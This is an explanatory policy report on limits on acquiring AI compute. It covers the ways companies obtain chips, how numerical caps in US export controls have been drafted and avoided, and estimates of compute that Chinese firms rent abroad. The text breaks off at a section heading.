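# How limits on acquiring AI compute are avoided, and how to design them

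## What a limit on acquiring compute is, and how compute is acquired

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few other companies design for AI work. A compute-acquisition cap is a legal or agreed limit on how much compute one buyer or country may buy or otherwise obtain. Governments are interested in such limits because the most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute, and because chips, unlike software and ideas, are physical, expensive and countable. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China on national security grounds. A cap could also apply at home, to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, if a government, or the developers by agreement, wanted to limit the growth of the most advanced AI.

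A limit on obtaining compute needs to define "obtain", because companies get compute in at least half a dozen ways, several of which do not look like buying anything. A cap that names only one of them leaves the rest unrestricted.

### Chips, and the units for counting them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers through an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Much of that arithmetic can run at the same time, so an AI chip has thousands of small calculating units that work in parallel. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. The amount of computing a job uses is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

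Nvidia's H100, the usual baseline for comparing AI chips, performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Under a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, reporting duties began at jobs of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) discussed the order as a basis for overseeing cloud companies. One H100 at full speed would need about 1,600 years to finish a job of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten thousand would need 58 days, and a hundred thousand would need less than six. Real jobs take several times longer, because chips wait for one another's results and much of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half the speed.

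This is why developers want thousands of chips in one place with a fast network between them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a dataset of more than 500 systems, reported that by 2025 the largest had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware, and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. The performance of the leading systems had been doubling every nine months.

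US export rules score a single chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The rate is doubled because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The most important threshold in current US law is 12 million aggregate TPP, which equals 758 H100s, or five racks of a newer Nvidia system with 72 chips in each, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

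Analysts more often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power as a mixed group of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents and an Amazon Trainium2 about 0.66, so a developer with 1,000 of each, plus 1,000 H100s, has roughly 2,300 + 660 + 1,000 = 3,960 H100-equivalents. The unit is useful because developers do mix chips. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

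Both scores are based on the manufacturer's specifications. They ignore how much memory a chip has and how well it communicates with other chips, so two fleets with the same score can perform quite differently on a real workload. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* acknowledges this limitation of H100-equivalents.

### How companies get compute

The simplest way to acquire compute is to buy chips and put them in one's own data center, but it is also the most expensive way to start. An Nvidia server with eight GPUs (the type of chip the H100 belongs to) can cost more than $400,000, not including the building and power. As a result, ownership has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

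Most of those five also rent compute out. Renting from a major cloud provider means using chips in the provider's data center over a network, usually under a contract of a year or more. Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, get most of their compute this way. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's 90% range is 1.25 to 2.19 million), mainly through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google. These cloud partners own virtually all of the hardware, so a cap on the chips a company *owns* would be a poor limit because it would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

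CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer kind of supplier that is smaller than the major providers and mainly rents out AI chips. Uptime Institute's *Neoclouds* (2025) estimated that there were 190 of them. Some still sign large contracts, and in March 2025 CoreWeave announced a five-year contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. Neoclouds also supply the major providers. In September 2025 Microsoft signed a five-year lease of chips from Nebius, another neocloud, for $17–19 billion. A developer that rents from Microsoft may therefore be using a neocloud's machines without having a contract with the neocloud, so a rule that sorts suppliers into major and minor must specify which of the two counts as the seller.

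A company can also lease a whole data center. Usually the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. In June 2025, CoreWeave signed two such leases with Applied Digital, each for 15 years and together worth $7 billion. Sometimes the provider also supplies the chips. Amazon's campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user. In economic substance, that arrangement is part cloud rental and part data center lease.

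A customer can also reserve chips for only days or weeks. Renting a thousand H100s for two weeks comes to 336,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $670,000 at $2 an hour, close to the price of one-year rentals in 2024. Buying a thousand H100s in new servers would cost some $50 million. Even if a short booking cost double the hourly rate, the customer would pay under 3% of the purchase price for the same computing power an owner would have during those two weeks.

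Finally, owners sell used chips, and companies that have contracted for more capacity than they need can sublet the surplus. In 2026, Anthropic added SpaceX's AI arm, a rival developer with its own chips, as a supplier. Big companies also plan for surplus in advance. Until 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity CoreWeave fails to sell, under a $6.3 billion agreement from September 2025.

### Four channels, and the line between avoidance and evasion

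Suppose a law reads: "No AI developer may purchase more than 100,000 H100-equivalents a year from a major cloud provider." A developer that has reached the limit can get more compute through four channels. It can buy from smaller suppliers, such as neoclouds, that are not major cloud providers. It can use leasing, and argue that a 15-year lease of a building, or of the machines inside it, is not a purchase. It can use resale between private parties, buying used chips or taking over another company's unexpired contract in a deal that no cloud provider sees. It can also make short-term deals, which fall outside the limit if the law counts only chips held on a certain date or exempts contracts below a certain size. A single deal, such as a five-week sublet of a neocloud's chips, can combine three of these channels.

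The last channel resembles a technical one that Heim and Egan warned about in 2023, in which customers might divide their work among several cloud companies so that no single company sees a reportable amount. They called this structuring, a banking term for splitting a cash deposit to stay under the reporting limit.

None of this has to be illegal. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that the rule, as written, does not apply. Evasion means breaking the rule, usually with concealment, such as by naming a false end user on a form or by diversion, which is moving a chip to a user or place its export was not authorized for. Better wording prevents avoidance, while inspections and penalties deter evasion, so a drafter who mistakes one for the other will strengthen the wrong part of the law.

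The line between avoiding a control and violating it is not always clear at the time. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced US chips rented them in other countries, and for years most lawyers treated this as avoidance. Heim and Egan wrote in December 2023 that the controls did not prohibit it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had itself advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. It adds that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently on the premise that it lacked that power. In November 2026 BIS nonetheless took the position that a 2023 rule had covered some of these rentals all along. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)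 calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and on this evidence they look weak. Until a court decides, the older rentals are best described as avoidance, though BIS now disputes this.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of organizations that need a license to receive controlled US goods. The listing is an administrative decision about risk, not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

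### The limits that exist in December 2026

The limits on compute now in force are US export controls, which apply to sales abroad and not to domestic sales. BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023 the license requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country need a license too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 to confirm this because exporters had come to doubt it. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing some sales to China. One condition directly limits quantity by requiring that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half the volume that goes to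 customers for use in the United States.

The newest control, the remote access rule, took effect on November 19, 2026, and limits how Chinese and certain other companies can rent AI chips abroad. It also requires licenses, with exceptions, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule rescinded the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which set chip limits by country and customer but which BIS never enforced.

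No law in force appears to cap what a domestic developer may buy or rent from cloud providers, and no such cap is close. The remote access rule by its terms does not cover chips in US data centers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter chip export controls and bills on the safety of AI models, but nothing on domestic purchases of compute. The nearest proposals are Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, and the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt construction of new data centers. The superintelligence bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

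Anyone drafting a domestic cap therefore has to use evidence from other kinds of limits, and export controls are the best source. They set numerical thresholds for chips, they have been in force for four years, and the buyers they restrict have had both money and a strong reason to look for gaps. BIS has had to amend the controls repeatedly as it found those gaps, so there is a public record of wording that failed.

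But export controls differ from a domestic cap in three ways. First, they began as controls on goods and operate when a chip is sold or shipped. Heim and Egan's main point in 2023 was that a government can do little about a chip after that. A cloud provider already meters each customer for billing and can cut off access at any time, so a cap on rented compute inside one country should be easier to check than anything BIS attempts abroad. Second, a foreign company may be beyond the reach of US courts, while investigators can subpoena a domestic developer, which also has auditors and lenders. Third, an export license mostly settles whether a chip may go to a given user, but a cap requires a running total of all the compute one buyer has obtained from every source. The export rules offer only a little experience of keeping such totals.

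OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was some 2,300 times the size of the 758 H100s at which the remote access rule starts to apply. A buyer seeking 758 chips might go unnoticed among 190 neoclouds, but a developer seeking another million could not expect to, since a fleet like OpenAI's draws 1.9 gigawatts, more than the average combined use of a million American homes. Secret evasion is therefore a smaller worry at home than the export record might suggest, and lawful avoidance is a larger one. The same developer could publicly lease an entire campus and still comply with a cap that counted only purchases from major cloud providers.

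## Choosing what to count and where to set the limit

A drafter could close that gap by extending the cap to every supplier and every kind of deal. The drafter then has to decide what to count, because the same developer can look small or very large depending on the measure.

Suppose a developer has owned 10,000 H100s since 2024, takes delivery of 5,000 more in January 2026, and rents 40,000 from a neocloud from April to June. Its total would be 5,000 under a cap on chips delivered in 2026 and 15,000 under a cap on chips held. It could use at most 55,000 H100s at once, though an inspector who came in December would find only 15,000. If every chip ran without a break, the developer would use about 25,000 H100-years of computation over the year (15,000 chips for twelve months, plus 40,000 for three).

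Each of these four quantities catches some of the channels for avoiding a cap and misses others.

| What the cap counts | Smaller suppliers | Leasing | Resale | Short-term deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered in a period | Catches purchases, misses rentals | Misses it, because the chips go to the lessor | Misses it, unless a resale counts as a delivery | Catches split purchases within the period, misses short rentals |
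| Chips held | Catches purchases, misses rentals | Misses it, unless "held" includes leased chips | Catches it, if the new owner reports | Misses chips that leave before the counting date |
| Computing power within reach at one moment | Catches both, if someone adds up all suppliers | Catches it | Catches it, if the new owner reports | Catches a high peak, misses a series of smaller bookings |
| Computation used over time | Catches both, if every supplier keeps a meter | Catches it, if the lessee keeps a meter | Catches it, if the new owner keeps a meter | Catches them |

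Deliveries are the easiest to check, since few companies make AI chips and every sale leaves an invoice. But limits on deliveries or holdings count chips against their owner, so they miss most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A cap on reach, the compute a developer can use at any one time, treats buying, leasing and renting alike. However, a customer could book one cluster after another without ever exceeding it. A cap on total computation would catch that customer, but it requires metering and wouldn't stop a developer from stockpiling chips to switch on later. For a domestic developer that rents most of its compute, reach looks like the best main quantity to limit, with a running total of computation as a backstop.

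Governments have mostly counted deliveries, and the remote access rule is the main exception. Most experience with writing numerical limits is therefore with delivery caps, and most of it comes from one regulation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted or capped buyers according to their country. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, about 30% of an H100's, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had enough computing power for their area. Without the second test, a buyer could have bought small, dense chips in bulk without using any of its allowance.

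BIS sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, had no quantity limit, provided the buyer was also headquartered in the group and signed a certificate. The certificate included a promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside the group for training the most advanced models. Sales to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, faced a presumption that BIS would refuse them. Every other country had a limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 49,899). BIS could raise the limit by up to 100% for a government that gave security assurances.

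BIS called the 790 million an "installed base", meaning chips in place, but it planned to calculate the total by adding up the licenses it issued from 2025 onward. That takes far less work than inspecting data centers, but it creates errors. Under the rule, chips stopped counting once their owners lost, scrapped, moved or resold them, even though a chip resold within the same country is still there. Transfers within a country needed a license, so BIS could count the chip again under its new owner, but an unlicensed resale would have made the total too low. The explanatory text also describes totaling licenses "in a given calendar year", while the regulation describes a cumulative count. The regulation would take precedence, but under the calendar-year reading a country could have filled its limit three times.

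Two carefully drafted provisions kept exporters from using up a country's limit on speculative sales. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for actual goods, and a license normally lasted one year.

Small orders needed no license. An exception called Low Processing Performance let one customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS defended the exception by saying that such quantities were well below what it takes to train the most advanced models, so ordinary buyers could continue unimpeded. That is true for a single customer in a single year. Even at full speed, 1,700 H100s would need 344 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold at which the same rule controlled the finished models.

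Over three years, however, the allowance could have given one customer 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100s. Ten unrelated customers could have received 807 million TPP, which is more than the limit for their entire country. The country limit would probably not have stopped them, because BIS was counting licensed chips and these chips needed no license. A hundred such customers could have received about 510,000 H100s.

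BIS had anticipated part of this. It defined the customer as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a corporate group could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. It also counted shipments from all exporters together and barred sales through distributors. But these rules did not stop separate companies from pooling their allowances. If ten of them had each bought 5,100 H100s and rented them all to one developer, none of those chips would have counted toward the developer's limit. The certificate for small orders, unlike the one for allied countries, had no clause about renting.

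The reporting duties also had a flaw. An exporter had to obtain a signed certificate from the customer before shipping and send BIS a copy within 30 days. It also had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and the customer had to report when it reached the yearly limit. Only the customer knew its total across all exporters, so the wording of the certificate mattered. In the explanatory text, the customer certifies that it has not reached the limit *and* that the new order will not take it over, but the certificate printed in the regulation contains only the first statement. A customer that had already received 26 million TPP could have signed it truthfully and then accepted 20 million more, exceeding the limit. The certificate also did not require a quantity, so BIS could not have calculated a running total from the certificates alone.

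Data center operators that passed a security review could acquire much more computing power. In each country, each operator could have up to 633 million TPP installed in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising quarterly to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000), and none of this counted against the country's 790 million. Companies from the allied group could instead apply for a worldwide authorization, which let them place at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the group and at most 7% in any one country there. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS wrote that it wanted the country limits to encourage operators to seek vetted status, so the low default limit was partly a way to get companies to accept security conditions.

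None of these limits ever applied. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that BIS would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The complaints were mainly about the country groups, and few were about small orders. Chipmakers argued that the limits could push countries toward Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that 120 nations had learned they might not be able to count on the United States for AI. Some AI companies supported the rule. The November 2026 rescission removed the small-order exception and the authorization for vetted operators, according to Holland & Knight. The rule is therefore useful as a detailed draft, but there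 is no evidence on whether buyers would have split their orders.

### Limits on sales to China in 2026

The next American limits eased controls by setting conditions under which chips could enter a country that the Diffusion Rule had shut out. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the computing power of an H100 and better memory, falls below both limits.

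The rule limits each seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume it ships for US use. The exporter has to report how many units it has already shipped in the United States and certify that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of each shipment. Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. In the same article, Jay Goldberg, an equities analyst, doubted that the government could enforce the caps, since Chinese companies had found ways to get such chips before.

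The more basic problem for drafters is that a limit on the seller's ratio does not limit any one buyer, so one Chinese company could in principle buy the whole allowance. The ratio is also based on all past US sales of the product. That total can only grow, so the allowance does not shrink when American customers move on to newer chips.

Press reports describe a later limit per buyer that is not in the January rule. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) described a possible cap of 75,000 chips for each Chinese customer, with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD counting toward the same total. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, from Nvidia or through intermediaries, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's later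 article *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* put the allowance at up to 100,000.

Even the lower figure, 75,000 H200s, comes to 1.19 billion TPP at 15,832 TPP each. That is one and a half times what BIS had planned to allow a middle-group country over three years under the Diffusion Rule. But ten buyers at 75,000 each would get 750,000 chips, well short of Khan's two million, so the buyer cap was the tighter limit as long as there were few buyers.

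The Chinese government then imposed limits of its own. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s on the mainland, and China's planning agency was approving every purchase individually. In November about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to a Reuters figure in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of this chip generation to China in the quarter that ended in October. For 600,000 chips that would be $4,000 each, which is implausibly low, so many of the chips in Hong Kong were probably not part of that quarter's sales. On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Beijing's approvals did more than either American cap to determine how many chips reached the mainland,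 so the episode is poor evidence about how well the caps were designed.

### The draft permit scheme

In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft that would have replaced the Diffusion Rule with permits for nearly all AI chip exports, including those to allies. According to a Reuters report in the Indian Express, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the conditions became stricter for larger installations. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government. Installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits from US officials. At 200,000 or more, the host country might have to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

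In the bottom tier, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that prevented them from being linked to others in a cluster. The usual way to counter the splitting of orders is to find out who is behind each one, whereas this condition is meant to make small lots useless to combine. It might stop a company from assembling a large training cluster through small purchases, but it would do much less to stop one that wanted chips to answer users' queries, since that work divides easily among separate groups of chips.

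The top tier had a common kind of gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, it applied to 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips under one company in one country. On that wording, a company could have stayed below it with 150,000 chips in each of two countries.

Khan thought the scheme could help against diversion, but criticized the license requirements as "overly broad" and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The department withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after circulating it. A former official quoted in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) attributed the withdrawal to differing views inside the administration. The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule in November has no comparable size tiers.

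### How high to set the limit

Lowering the limit makes it harder to avoid by splitting a purchase among several buyers, but it also covers more people nobody meant to regulate. Suppose someone wants 100,000 H100s in a year without a license. They would need 500 separate buyers if the license-free allowance were 200 chips each, 59 at the Diffusion Rule's 1,700, and two at 50,000.

The burden of a low limit depends on who buys chips in that quantity. The Diffusion Rule's allowance of 1,700 H100s would have spared universities, hospitals and most companies, because that many chips in new servers cost over $85 million. BIS estimated that the whole rule would add only 800 submissions. An allowance of 200 chips would have extended the rule to buyers who spend $10 million, a much larger group that poses far less risk.

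A drafter can soften the trade-off by setting separate thresholds for reporting and for asking permission, as the Diffusion Rule did with its notice at about 200 H100s. The seller only has to send an email, and a regulator who receives enough notices can see fifty similar orders going to one city, provided the notices state quantities and name the parent company.

The choice is easier for a domestic cap on frontier developers than it was for BIS, because these developers' fleets are far larger than anything an ordinary buyer needs. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would affect only companies with access to roughly $5 billion of hardware, and so almost no ordinary users. A developer trying to avoid the limit by splitting its fleet would have to divide it into a few very large pieces. Preventing this would depend mainly on the aggregation rule, which decides which buyers count as one.

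### How limits age

If a limit is set as a number of chips, the computing power it allows depends on which chips the buyer picks. A thousand Google TPUv7s have more than three times the computing power of a thousand Amazon Trainium2s. As manufacturers bring out faster chips, the same limit allows more computing power every year. The January rule reduces this effect for China by capping the performance of each chip. Even so, a buyer that filled a 75,000-chip quota with chips just under 21,000 TPP would get a third more computing power than one that chose H200s.

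A limit in TPP avoids that problem but becomes stricter as hardware improves. If the leading AI supercomputers keep doubling in performance every nine months, a TPP limit set at the size of the largest system would allow only a sixteenth of the largest system three years later. It would also start to restrict smaller buyers, because newer chips each use up more of the allowance. The yearly 26.9 million TPP would cover 1,700 H100s but only about 740 TPUv7s.

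A fixed TPP limit is correct if the aim is to stop growth, but the limit has to rise if the aim is to keep buyers some distance behind the frontier. The Diffusion Rule's limits for vetted operators had the second aim. BIS set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need, and they doubled on average every eight months from early 2025 to early 2027. The general limit for a country stayed at 790 million TPP. A single vetted operator could hold somewhat less than that at the start, and more than six times that amount by 2027.

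BIS published no figures for the years after 2027 and promised annual reviews instead. Relying on later revision is risky. In May 2025 the Commerce Department promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, and the replacement took 18 months. A drafter who wants a limit to change over time should put the schedule or formula in the text, along with the figure that applies if a review never happens.

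## How much compute is rented where buying is restricted

The 75,000-chip allowance for Chinese buyers applied only to purchases. King pointed out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) that a company that had used up its allowance of H200s could still rent any number of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips abroad.

Chinese companies rented compute on a large scale. According to the most recent estimate, about a fifth of the compute available to them was in foreign data centers by November 2026. Most of China's compute still came from chips inside the country, whether Chinese-made, legally imported or smuggled. But renting was the only way to use Blackwell chips without smuggling them, and Chinese labs wanted Nvidia's best chips to train their main models.

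### How an offshore lease works

Renting chips abroad usually involves several companies. One builds the servers, another buys them, a third may own the building, and sometimes an intermediary signs the contract. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes one case, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a California server maker reportedly part-owned by the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks, containing 2,304 chips, to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. By October 2025 Indosat had installed them at its own site in Jakarta. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, uses the chips.

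Indosat bought the chips only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech, and INF Tech had signed a contract. So both the exporter and the buyer knew who would use the chips before the chips left for Jakarta. If a rule had required exporters to report the expected user, the exporter would already have had that information.

In larger deals, a separate company often rents out the data center space. Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, which runs the buildings.

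An intermediary makes the user harder to identify, because a regulator who checks only the provider's direct customer will find the intermediary. Datasection, a Japanese AI infrastructure company, bought 5,000 Blackwell B200s for a planned data center in Osaka. In July 2025 it announced a three-year contract for their use worth $406 million (*Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order*, 2025). It described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers, and dealt with it through a partner, NowNaw Japan. NowNaw had share capital of ¥10 million (about $69,000), and a single shareholder held 90% of it.

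A second Datasection contract, for a site in Sydney, followed in October. Datasection's *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) values the contract at $891 million over three years plus a $74 million setup fee, after a switch to the newer B300 chip. Datasection again bought the hardware itself, ordering 10,000 B300s from the server maker Inventec two months after the customer signed (Datasection, 2025).

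According to Wccftech, the Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter, and put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion for access to much of Datasection's 15,000 chips. Datasection's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny this. The reported value matches the company's announcements, since the Osaka contract and the original $800 million Sydney contract total $1,206 million.

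These deals typically last much longer than an ordinary cloud rental. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. The cost of the chips helps explain why. In May 2026, Datasection agreed to pay about $325 million for 5,080 B300s, or $64,000 for each chip with its share of the server (Datasection, 2026). The Sydney customer pays $29,700 a year per chip, if its contract covers all 10,000. At that rate, the chips take more than two years to pay for, before electricity, rent and interest, and at half that rate they would take more than four.

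Operators also borrow to buy the hardware. Datasection was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion from an investment firm to fund its chip purchases, according to W.Media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Lenders want borrowers to have enough contracted income to repay them, since chips lose value as newer models appear. Datasection's contracts with its customer NowNaw run for three years, and only Datasection can choose to extend them to five.

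A five-year lease at a fixed price gives the user most of what an owner has. A drafter could therefore treat any lease that covers most of a chip's useful life as an acquisition, whoever holds title.

### From a few thousand chips to hundreds of thousands

Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, planned a much larger purchase to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Aolani would buy about 36,000 B200s from Aivres and run them in Malaysia. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth, according to Reuters' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear who would pay. A supplier that expands 25-fold to serve one customer is relying on that customer's credit, so ByteDance would have been the buyer in economic terms, though Aolani would have owned the chips.

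Oracle's lease to Tencent involved more chips. It would have given Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips for five years, in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia, for about $7 billion, with some 30% paid up front. According to The Straits Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says*, the Financial Times reported in early November 2026 that Oracle had canceled the deal after US officials expressed concern. The lease broke no rule that BIS was then enforcing. According to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited the company and asked it to support Chinese-made chips.

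The largest sites are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In November, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, searched Epoch AI's data on individual large data centers for sites with probable Chinese tenants. It found that capacity at such sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three Johor sites, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge, held roughly 94% of the overseas total.

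ByteDance is probably the main user, but the evidence is indirect. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a company it describes as having "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Oracle also supplies ByteDance from several data centers in Malaysia.

The best publicly documented cases, INF Tech's and Datasection's, together make up under 4% of the compute Chinese companies are thought to rent. Epoch AI rates a B200 at about 2.5 H100s, so INF Tech's chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. Datasection's 15,000 chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s if a B300 counts the same as a B200.

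### Estimates of the total

Nobody outside the cloud companies has a full count, and the companies do not publish one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave an estimate in April, and ChinaTalk made another in November. King's estimate came in May. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports a forecast that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made in October.

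| Estimate | Compute rented abroad, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | Between 670,000 and 9 million | No single figure |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | No figure reported | 24% by the end of 2026 |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth, or a third of what can train frontier models |

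ChinaTalk's April estimate of Chinese compute added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals. For rentals, it used press reports and tender documents to assign a range to each known or suspected project, and included a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A program then repeatedly picked a random value from every range and added them up, which gave a median and a spread. ChinaTalk called rentals "the mother of all uncertainties", and the largest single unknown was a cluster in Johor that Oracle supplies to ByteDance.

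A second article in ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users, and reached the same total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The authors had not compared numbers beforehand, so the agreement gives some support to the total. It gives much less support to the rental figure, because a different mix of rented and domestic chips could meet the same demand.

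King's range is wide because its two ends measure different things. The upper end is the amount of compute that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and what US frontier labs use, which left 11 million. Further adjustments brought the figure to 9 million. The lower end adds up the deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower end, if the reports are accurate.

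ChinaTalk's figure for the compute Chinese companies rent rose slightly from April to November, although its share of their total compute fell from more than a third to a fifth. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, more than twice April's figure. Some of that increase is real growth, and some probably comes from the new model counting more compute inside China.

The November figure also provides a check on the earlier ones. If Chinese companies rented 1.2 million in November, and the sites in Johor and Batam had added 700,000 since January, rentals at the start of the year were around 500,000. Steady growth would have brought them to about 750,000 by April, which is toward the bottom of ChinaTalk's April range and close to King's lower figure, so the April median was probably too high. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because all these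 estimates rely on many of the same press reports, and small rentals inside ordinary data centers are easy to miss.

Chinese companies together rented 1.2 million, about two-thirds of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and nearly twice what smugglers had brought into China by then. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the smuggled amount at 660,000.

ChinaTalk gives rented chips more weight for training because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. In April, it had argued that network delays would keep Chinese companies from using distant chips for large training runs. The later view is more plausible because the chips that have to work together are all in Johor, and engineers in Beijing only need to send them instructions and data.

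### Did they rent because they could not buy?

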